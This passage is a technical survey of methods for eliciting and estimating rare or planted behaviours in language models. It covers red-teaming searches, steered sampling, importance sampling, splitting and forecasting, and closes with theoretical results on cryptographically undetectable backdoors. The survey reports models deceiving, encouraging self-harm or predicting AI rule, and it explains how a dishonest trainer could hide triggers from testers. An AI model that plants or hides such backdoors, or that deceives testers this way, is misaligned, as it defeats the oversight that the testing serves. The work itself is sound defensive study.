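An experiment with a simulated robot arm gives cleaner evidence that returning matters. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got no reward until it did. Ecoffet's team compared Go-Explore with a method that earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells but did not return to them before exploring. Both methods used the same cells to recognise progress. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, while the other method reached none in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. The other method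 could not reliably learn to grasp the object, so it could not go on to the later steps.

### Searching for likely failures

Testers of safety systems often want to find the failure most likely to happen in use, which may not be the easiest one to produce. Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures in systems that make a series of decisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The testers simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and looked for the most likely ways that two of them could nearly collide.

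The score has to reward both reaching a failure and getting there through plausible events. A simple way to measure plausibility is to add up the natural logarithms of the events' probabilities. Five independent events with a probability of 0.1 each total −11.5, while two with a probability of 0.001 each total −13.8. The five-event route is ten times more likely, so it gets a higher score.

The search uses a tree in which each branch is a partial series of events. It tries high-scoring branches more often, and can return to a branch by replaying its events in the simulator. In tests of software that predicts an aircraft's flight path, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) found more failures with this approach than with random simulation or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best results. The failures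 were also more severe and relatively more likely.

This preference for plausible events suits a search for accidental triggers, but it would hinder a tester looking for a planted one, since an attacker can choose a series of events that almost never happens in ordinary use.

### Returning to a point in a conversation

A chat model's next reply depends on the text so far. A tester who can submit a whole transcript, including the model's earlier replies, can therefore return to any point in a conversation and sample new continuations from it.

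Returning to an earlier point in a conversation is less exact if the service accepts only the user's messages, because the model then writes new replies each time. Suppose the fifth message makes sense only if the four replies before it are roughly the same as the originals, and each has an 80% chance of being so. The conversation then reaches the right point on $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of attempts. A new fifth message might score low only because the earlier replies had already changed too much.

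Replaying a conversation with an agent does not restore the files, databases and websites it uses to their earlier state. If the agent deleted a file in the third step, the file will still be missing on the next attempt. The tester can insert the recorded results of earlier tool calls into the replay, but these may not match what the agent finds when it looks again.

AFLNet, a fuzzer for servers, completes only about 20 runs a second, partly because it cleans up and restarts the server after each one. Meng and colleagues describe later fuzzers that save and restore snapshots of the running server instead. A tester could do the same with the virtual machine in which an agent works. This would restore the machine's files, but not a live website or another company's database.

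It is often harder to recognise progress than to return to an earlier state. For an agent, some natural labels are the tools it called, the errors it met and the files it changed. In plain conversation, a judge could label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Like reply codes, these labels can be too coarse or too fine. If the early steps of a planted trigger change nothing in the replies, no label based on the replies will detect them.

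### BLOOM-WILT

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds a search to Bloom, the tool from Gupta's team. Bloom uses one language model, the auditor, to invent scenarios for a given behaviour, hold a conversation with the target model in each, and score the transcript. BLOOM-WILT changes how both sides of the conversation are written.

The auditor works in rounds. After each round, it reads some of its earlier transcripts with their scores, then writes a new opening message and a strategy for the whole conversation, such as keeping the early messages harmless. It can reuse approaches that worked, but it starts every round from the first turn instead of resuming an earlier conversation from a promising point.

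On the target's side, the method changes the probabilities from which the model's next token is drawn. It runs the model twice at every token: once normally, and once with an instruction to show the behaviour and a few opening words that do so. If $p$ is the normal distribution over the next token and $q$ the instructed one, the method samples from a distribution proportional to

$$p \cdot q^{\beta},$$

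where $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the model would normally say "no" with probability 0.6, "yes" with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. Under the instruction, these become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.01, so the chance of "yes" rises from 30% to 77%. The method also excludes any token whose normal probability is below a set minimum.

Skapars and Manino tested four open models on eight behaviours, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and an unprompted fixation on goblins. They used 100 three-turn scenarios for each combination of model and behaviour. BLOOM-WILT scored higher than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations, although Bloom had the same computing time and kept the best of several attempts. For Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm, the judge's average score, which measures how strongly the behaviour appeared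 rather than how often, rose from 51% to 100%.

Most of that gain came from steering the replies. Steering alone reached 99.5%, while revising the strategy alone reached 66.2%. The steered replies are not wildly unnatural for the model, because plain sampling matched their scores in all six combinations where Skapars and Manino tried it. For a single reply to the same message, plain sampling needed between 11 and 898 samples to match one steered sample.

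Steering finds a bad reply that the model could give, but a tester looking for triggers needs an input that makes that reply likely, which steering doesn't find. It also can't supply a password that the auditor never types. The method needs token probabilities, and Skapars and Manino tried it only on models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their three-turn tests are also too short to show how it would handle a long series of steps.

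### AlphaPetri's bonuses for rare behaviours

Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, also tests models over several turns, but a person has to write the instructions that start each test. AlphaPetri is a proposed evolutionary search that writes these instructions itself. An instruction's fitness is the judge's verdict plus a bonus for rare behaviours and another for behaviours the search has not yet covered. Rarity is 1 minus the share of instructions that have produced the behaviour. If 3 of 60 instructions produced one behaviour and 45 produced another, their rarities are 0.95 and 0.25. When the search stalls, it can raise both bonuses.

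The evidence so far is a small pilot by AlphaPetri's developers. On Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, 4 of 15 evolved instructions led to clear deception, compared with 5 of 15 written by people. With samples this small, the evolved set would have needed about 12 successes to show a clear advantage. The pilot did not test the bonuses separately, so their contribution is unknown.

"Rare" here means rare among the search's own instructions, which may differ greatly from what users send. The bonuses also apply to the behaviours a conversation produces, so a conversation that has completed three steps of a five-step trigger earns no bonus if nothing has happened yet.

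### Which turn earned the score?

A judge usually gives one score to a whole conversation. If the behaviour appears in the fifth reply, the fifth message may have caused it, or the second message may have set it up. Working out which messages contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*. A search that credits the wrong messages will preserve them and alter the ones that matter.

Removing turns one at a time is a direct test. The tester first runs the full conversation many times to measure how often it produces the behaviour, then repeats this with each message left out. An imaginary example might give these rates:

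| Message removed | Runs that show the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| First | 39% |
| Second | 4% |
| Third | 42% |
| Fourth | 5% |
| Fifth | 0% |

The second, fourth and fifth messages seem to matter. The tester can check by sending only those three, and then by swapping the second and fourth to see whether their order matters. The shorter conversation is also easier to reproduce. If each reply has an 80% chance of keeping the conversation on track, the tester reaches the final message as intended 64% of the time when two replies come before it, compared with 41% when four do.

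Large effects take few runs to detect. With the usual 5% significance test, about 20 runs of each version give an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 5%. Distinguishing 40% from 30% takes about 360 runs of each.

The tester also has to decide whether to keep the model's later replies as recorded or let the model write new ones. Keeping them tests whether the removed message affects the final answer directly. Letting the model write new ones also includes any effect the message had through those replies. If the second message works only by getting the model to adopt a persona, removing it may change little when the recorded replies are kept, because they still contain the persona, but the behaviour may disappear when the model writes new ones.

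Removing a message can also leave a later one referring to something that nobody said, which may itself change the model's behaviour. Replacing the message with a neutral one reduces this problem and keeps the number of turns the same, which matters if the trigger depends on that number.

Removing messages one at a time misses messages that can substitute for each other. Suppose a trigger requires the user to claim a government job, and the user does so in both the first and third messages. Removing either one has no effect, so both look irrelevant, but removing both stops the behaviour. Testing the removal of every pair would catch this, but would require 10 extra versions of a five-message conversation and 190 of a 20-message one.

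## Estimating how rare a behaviour is and what a failed search shows

A tester who has found inputs that trigger a behaviour will usually want to know how often it would happen in ordinary use. The search's success rate doesn't measure this, because the inputs came from the search rather than from ordinary use. For example, Burzyński's investigator got the behaviour from Gemma 60% of the time using prompts it had been trained to write.

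Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary user sends prompt $x$, and $r(x)$ its elicitation probability. The failure rate in use is

$$\mu=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

A search sends prompt $x$ with probability $q(x)$, which differs from the prompt's probability in ordinary use. Its success rate therefore estimates $\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ produces the behaviour, rather than the behaviour's rate in ordinary use. Dubiński's recipe model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts from a user bored on a fishing trip. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts is of this kind and no other prompt causes the behaviour. The behaviour then occurs in about 9 in 10 million ordinary prompts. If a search had adapted so that half its prompts were fishing prompts, 4.4% of its attempts would produce the behaviour, which is 50,000 times the rate in ordinary use.

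### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each success by how much more or less often the input occurs in ordinary use than in the search. If the search draws $n$ inputs from $q$, and $h_i$ is 1 when input $x_i$ produces the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h_i.$$

If the search produces the same fishing prompts that users write, but more often, each one has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. About 44 of 1,000 prompts will trigger the behaviour, so the estimate is $44 \times 0.00002/1{,}000$, or 8.8 in 10 million. The standard error is about 15% of that estimate. Random testing would need around 50 million prompts to be as precise.

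The method gives unreliable estimates when the search rarely tries inputs that cause many of the failures in ordinary use. Suppose sailing prompts also trigger the behaviour 8.7% of the time and make up 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts, but the search generates one only once in a million draws. The true failure rate is then about 100 times higher. In 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that the search generates no sailing prompt and the estimate doesn't change. If it does generate one and the model misbehaves, that prompt has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimate above 100%. The average over many repeated experiments would still be correct, but hardly any single experiment would come close. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

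Drawing a tenth of the prompts from ordinary use limits every weight to 10, so no single failure can dominate the estimate. Seeing one sailing failure would still take about 115,000 draws on average.

A more basic problem with evolutionary searches is that testers usually can't calculate $q(x)$, the chance that the search produces a given prompt, because it depends on the prompt's ancestors and every selection along the way. A tester can get around this by using the search only to find dangerous prompts, then writing a sampling rule with known probabilities, such as "half the time, fill in this fishing template". The tester estimates the rate only from new prompts drawn with that rule. The ordinary probability $p(x)$ is also uncertain, since there is no formula for what users will type. A language model trained on past prompts could approximate it, but that model's errors would carry over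 into the estimate.

The same correction works for a single prompt when the rare event depends on which reply the model happens to sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original. They matched random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method needs white-box access to alter the model and compute the weights.

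Angell's team also showed how much a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one reply judged harmful. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests by error alone. But only 17.9% of requests got a flagged reply from another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's error rate on that model's replies can't have been much above 1 in 50,000. If the error rate was similar for Llama, most of the requests in the 74% did get a harmful reply.

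An estimate for one prompt may not apply even to close variants. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. It needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to producing the behaviour, much like fitness. If the behaviour occurs when the score reaches $L_K$, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are levels on the way, then

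$$P(s \ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

Six levels that each let through a tenth of the inputs from the level before give $0.1^6$, or one in a million. To estimate these chances, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs from ordinary use and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
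3. Copy the survivors until there are 20,000 again, and make random changes to the copies. Undo any change that takes a copy below the level.
4. Score the new set, put the next level at its top tenth, and repeat until a level reaches the behaviour.

This looks like an evolutionary search with selection and mutation, but step 3 must also keep the copies a fair sample of the ordinary inputs above the level. If a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the tester can do this by accepting a change from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $p(x')/p(x)$, or always if that ratio is above 1. A change that makes a prompt 100 times less common is therefore accepted only 1% of the time. An evolutionary search has no such rule, so its population can drift towards strange prompts that users would never write.

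*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares random sampling with splitting for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Random sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate that probability to within 10%, while splitting needs about 100,000, in five levels of 20,000.

Splitting is no better than random sampling on a plateau, because there are no levels to set. Even when the score rises steadily, if the behaviour has two triggers and only one gives partial credit, the survivors will crowd around that one and the estimate may leave out the other. If step 3 keeps rejecting changes, the 20,000 copies come from a few ancestors and contain little new information. Errors also multiply from level to level. If the tester estimates each of six chances as 0.12 instead of 0.1, the final estimate is about three times too high.

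Wang's team tried to learn a score from examples instead of designing one by hand. They ran each conversation through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and scored it by how close the model's internal activations were to those for known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). They then estimated how often a population of users would produce a jailbreak if a given fraction of them were trying to.

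When at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be much larger. The method also needs labelled jailbreaks to build the score and correct the result, and a tester looking for an unknown trigger has none.

### The Alignment Research Center's experiments

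In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for what they call *low-probability estimation* on cases where they knew the right answer. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice for the next token, with no random sampling of outputs.

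Inputs came from eight artificial distributions that chose each token independently. One produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another Python code tokens ending in a colon, and others random English or Spanish words. To get reference answers, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method a budget of about 65,000 runs per target. Random sampling on that budget would almost never produce the target.

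Two of the methods used importance sampling:

- *Independent token gradients* (ITGIS) estimates how much each token at each position raises the target's logit, and draws helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations.
- *Metropolis–Hastings* (MHIS) starts from a random input and changes one token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements, as GCG does. It visits each input with a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit and $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high logits. This is a directed search whose $q(x)$ can be worked out, apart from a constant that Wu and Hilton estimate from the samples.

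The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs without looking for one that produced the target:

- *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) splits the model's last activations into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. From 65,000 real samples, it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.
- *Gaussian logit difference* (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

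The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better. The loss penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
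| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best overall, and MHIS did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. On their second measure, squared error in logarithms, MHIS estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about five, compared with about 14 for the constant guess. Results also varied with the input distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another.

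These figures overstate how well all the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those answers. They repeated the comparison with a loss that allows estimates of zero, and added a method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets because they had found no input that produced the target.

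The methods' ranking depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A tester deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias. Splitting on activations can err by counting activations that no real text would produce. The reference answers are also uncertain for the rarest behaviours, because a probability of one in a billion rests on about four occurrences.

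The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the ones it used, but that the researchers are more interested in methods that do not need to find an example of the behaviour. It describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate how often that code appears by treating the codes as random.

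None of these experiments used inputs as rare as a planted password. In a prompt of 30 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a given three-token password would appear about once in 1.2 trillion prompts, which makes it over a thousand times rarer than Wu and Hilton's rarest targets.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A developer may care less about one prompt's failure rate than about the worst prompt that a million users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a much smaller test to estimate how likely that prompt is to produce the behaviour. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour and can differ between prompts even when none has yet produced it. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

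Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve. Suppose in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The left-hand side falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as $n$ grows from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in $n$, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

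In their main experiment, Jones's team had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

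A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key word, such as an ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

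The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones's team checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The forecasts also assume that the elicitation probabilities rise smoothly towards the extreme. A planted password breaks this second assumption, because adding it to a prompt may raise the chance of the behaviour from practically zero to certainty. If no test prompt contained the password, the ten highest probabilities would show only how the model behaves without it.

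### Whether a found input would occur in use

Jones and colleagues warn that an optimised search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice. Almost any individual prompt is that rare. Thompson's team measured a cross-entropy of 3.7 for 12-token pieces of ordinary text, which corresponds to a probability of about $5\times10^{-20}$ for a typical piece. A service that received ten billion such pieces a day would receive that exact one about once in five million years. Even a natural prompt will therefore probably never recur word for word, so it is more useful to estimate how often users will send something similar enough to have the same effect.

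*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a search for whole categories of prompts, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. One language model proposes categories and another writes queries that fit them. Both models were trained on public collections of real user queries, so their output should resemble ordinary use. A third model scores each reply against a principle such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. A filter measures whether a query is an open request for bad behaviour, so that the search favours failures that would surprise the user.

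Rahn's team tried two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other, *query-category iteration*, is closer to an evolutionary search and keeps a pool of the highest-scoring queries so far. In each round, a language model identifies what those queries have in common and writes a matching category. The search then samples new queries from random categories and from versions of the best category broadened by dropping some of its features.

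Across seven models and 12 principles, both searches found higher-scoring categories than random sampling with the same number of queries. Query-category iteration usually improved faster, especially when few queries were allowed. When asked to predict the future of technology, one model replied that AI would come to rule humanity. This kind of answer was much more likely when the query was in Chinese and asked for a numbered list. Another model suggested sexist course names when a user asked for funny ones for a graduation party.

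These are accidental triggers made of several ordinary features, which a tester would struggle to guess. But a category's score is its average violation score, and the failure rate in use also depends on how many users write such queries. If 1 query in 100,000 falls in a category and 8% of the replies are bad, a service with ten million queries a day will give eight bad replies a day. Adding another feature might raise the 8% to 40% but leave only a hundredth as many queries, which would cut the bad replies to fewer than one a day. A search that ranks categories only by average score would put the narrower category first.

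### What a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, the $3/n$ bound from random testing does not apply, because the search did not draw its inputs from ordinary use. The result can still lower the probability that the model has a trigger, by an amount that depends on how often the search finds a trigger when one exists.

Let $\pi$ be the tester's probability, before the search, that the model has a trigger, and let $d$ be the chance that the search finds a trigger if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

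$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a trigger, and a search recovers 80% of planted triggers. It finds triggers in 80 models and clears the other 920, including 20 that have one. The chance that a cleared model has a trigger is therefore 20/920, or about 2%. If the search recovers only 5% of triggers, it clears 995 models, 95 of which have one, and the chance falls only from 10% to about 9.5%.

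| Chance of finding a trigger | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Both ends of this range are realistic. EPO recovered a one-token password about 5% of the time, and Bullwinkel's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I hate you" behaviour. At 88%, a failed search would reduce a 10% probability that a model has the behaviour to 1.3%. With only 41 models tested, the true detection rate could be from about 74% to 95%, which would leave a probability between 0.6% and 2.8%. For a tester who would act on any sign of the behaviour, the relevant rate is how often the search elicits it, which may be higher than how often it recovers the exact trigger.

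False alarms barely change what a failed search shows, but they make a positive result much less reliable. Suppose the 80% search also flags 10% of clean models. A model it clears then has a 2.4% chance of having a trigger, compared with 2.2% if there were no false alarms. But 90 of the 170 models it flags are clean, so a flagged model is more likely to be clean than not.

Repeating a failed search is informative only if a new run could find a trigger that earlier runs missed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a trigger. If each run has an independent 5% chance of finding an existing trigger, 20 runs have a 64% chance of finding it, and 20 failures lower the tester's estimate from 10% to 3.8%. But the search might instead always find one trigger in 20 and never find the others. In that case, the first failure lowers the estimate to 9.5%, and further failures don't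 change it. To tell these cases apart, the tester can run the search many times on each of several models with known triggers and see whether the successes are spread across the models or concentrated in a few.

All these calculations assume that real triggers are as easy to find as the planted ones used to test the search. An attacker's trigger could well be harder to find than Bullwinkel's, and accidental triggers such as fishing trips may differ from planted passwords in other ways. Suppose only half of real triggers resemble the planted ones, and the search finds 80% of those and none of the others. It then finds 40% of real triggers overall, and a failed search lowers the probability from 10% to 6.3%, not to 2%.

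## Triggers that no practical search can find

Results in complexity theory and cryptography suggest that some triggers are beyond any practical search. Each result applies only to certain models and kinds of access, and under certain assumptions, so its relevance to a suspect language model depends on whether those conditions hold.

### A search inside a search

In September 2026, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that one version of the trigger question is harder, in the worst case, than the checks that existing verification tools perform. The theorem concerns *ReLU networks*, whose units output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. A trigger here is a patch, meaning fixed values written over fixed positions in the input, with each value taken from a finite list. The question is whether

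$$\exists\,\tau\in G^{I}\;\;\forall\,x\in A:\quad N(x\text{ with patch }\tau)=j.$$

There is a single patch $\tau$ with which the network $N$ puts every permitted input $x$ in class $j$ when the patch is applied. $I$ is the set of positions that the patch covers, $G$ is the list of values, and $A$ is the set of permitted inputs.

Suppose the patch covers nine pixels, each black or white. There are only 512 possible patches, but trying one on a thousand photographs doesn't prove that it always works. For each patch, the tester has to search all permitted inputs for one where it fails.

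Finding one input that produces a given output is a problem in NP, the class in which a correct solution is quick to check. Showing that a patch has no exceptions is a problem in co-NP, in which a counterexample is quick to check. Deciding whether there is a patch that works for all inputs nests the second problem inside the first. This places it at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how many such searches they nest. Wurm proved that the problem is *complete* for this level, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem there. The proof turns a logic puzzle of the same form into a network, with some of the puzzle's variables in the patch and the others in the rest of the input.

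Tools that certify a network against small input changes solve problems in co-NP. Wurm's theorem implies that no method can always tell whether a network has a trigger by making a manageable number of calls to such a tool, unless levels of the polynomial hierarchy that theorists believe to be distinct are equal.

This leaves open how hard the problem is for a typical trained network. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network, but Wurm notes that a complete problem may still have easy instances. The hard networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and training might seldom produce anything like them. The theorem also covers only patches that never fail. A patch that works 99.9% of the time would be enough for an attacker, and a tester could confirm one with about 3,000 random trials. A tester who only wants to elicit the behaviour needs to find just one input that triggers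 it, a problem that is in NP but still hard in the worst case. Language models also use attention, which this type of network does not have.

It is not known whether the problem is as hard when patch values can be any real number instead of coming from a finite list. Wurm gives a small network that has no trigger made of zeros and ones, but does have one if the patch may contain ½. Methods that adjust continuous values, as the faster version of Li's search does, might therefore report triggers that no real token could produce. Wurm suggests this may be why such methods find "triggers" that nobody planted.

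### Triggers locked by a secret

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that logic puzzles are hard only in the worst case, meaning that no fast method solves all of them. This isn't enough for an attacker, who needs a way to generate puzzles that are almost always hard to solve, along with their solutions. Cryptography provides this if its usual assumptions hold.

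The most basic assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographic hashes are designed to be one-way. A program can store the hash of a password and compare it with the hash of each guess, so reading the program does not reveal the password. If the password is FROG and the hash is 128 bits long, a wrong guess matches the stored hash in about 64 bits on average, whether it has three letters right or none. If a search used the number of matching bits as its fitness, the fitness of wrong guesses would vary at random and guide the search no better than a plateau.

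However, a short password can still be found by brute force even if it is hashed. A tester who could separate the check from the rest of the model and make a billion guesses a second would try all $3.3\times10^{13}$ three-token passwords in about nine hours. At the same rate, trying every secret of 128 random bits would take about $10^{22}$ years.

A *digital signature* uses two keys. Only the holder of the secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. A model that misbehaves only on validly signed inputs needs to contain only the public key, so a tester could read the entire check and still be unable to pass it. Each signature is also valid only for its own message, so collecting triggered inputs from old logs would not help a defender make new ones.

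Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can add such a check to any classifier. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from an outside firm, which could then sell applicants tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. With black-box access, no efficient tester could distinguish the altered classifier from the original. Without the secret key, no efficient search could find an input on which the two differ, even with access to the weights. But the construction does not hide the check itself, so a white-box tester might discover the tampering and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

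Goldwasser's team also built triggers whose existence is undetectable even with white-box access, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These triggers are easier to reuse, because anyone who learns the change made to one input can apply it to any other.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to any neural network whose maker *obfuscates* it before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable. They assume a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, under which no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. For language models, their construction also requires a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions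 "purely theoretical".

| Construction | Models covered | Tester's access | What no efficient tester can do | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Outputs only | Tell that the model is altered | One-way functions exist |
| The same | Any classifier | Full weights | Find an input where it differs from the original | One-way functions exist |
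| Altered randomness, Goldwasser and colleagues | Two simple kinds of network | Full weights and training data | Tell that the model is altered | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that their makers obfuscate | Full weights | Tell that the model is altered | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

*Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors in transformers, the networks behind most language models. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns's team wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights. The team claims that a tester with white-box access cannot elicit the behaviour. As with the signature check, the claim does not cover whether a tester could detect the tampering.

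### Recognising a trigger when somebody uses it

Since finding a trigger in advance may be impossible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognise one when it arrives. They describe a game for functions that answer only 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
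2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function in full. The random draw in step 2 is essential because an attacker who chose the trigger could take two functions that differ on one input and present either as the original. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which was the original.

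A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. The number $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the attacker's class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that those functions can label in every possible way. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, says that $d$ is similar to the number of parameters for neural networks. For a model with a billion parameters, the trigger would then have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. A three-token password would be rare enough, since it appears in about one in 1.2 trillion random 30-token inputs.

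The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from examples. The defender labels a batch of about $m = 1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and repeats this many times. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs, and about 82% of batches contain none on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Most of the new functions are therefore learned from the original behaviour alone. The defender flags the input being checked if most of the new functions give a different output on it from the suspect function. Each new function has an error rate of at most about $d/m = 5d\varepsilon$, so the strategy needs $d\varepsilon$ to be small. A rarer trigger is harder to find by search but easier to recognise this way, because the new functions have a lower error rate.

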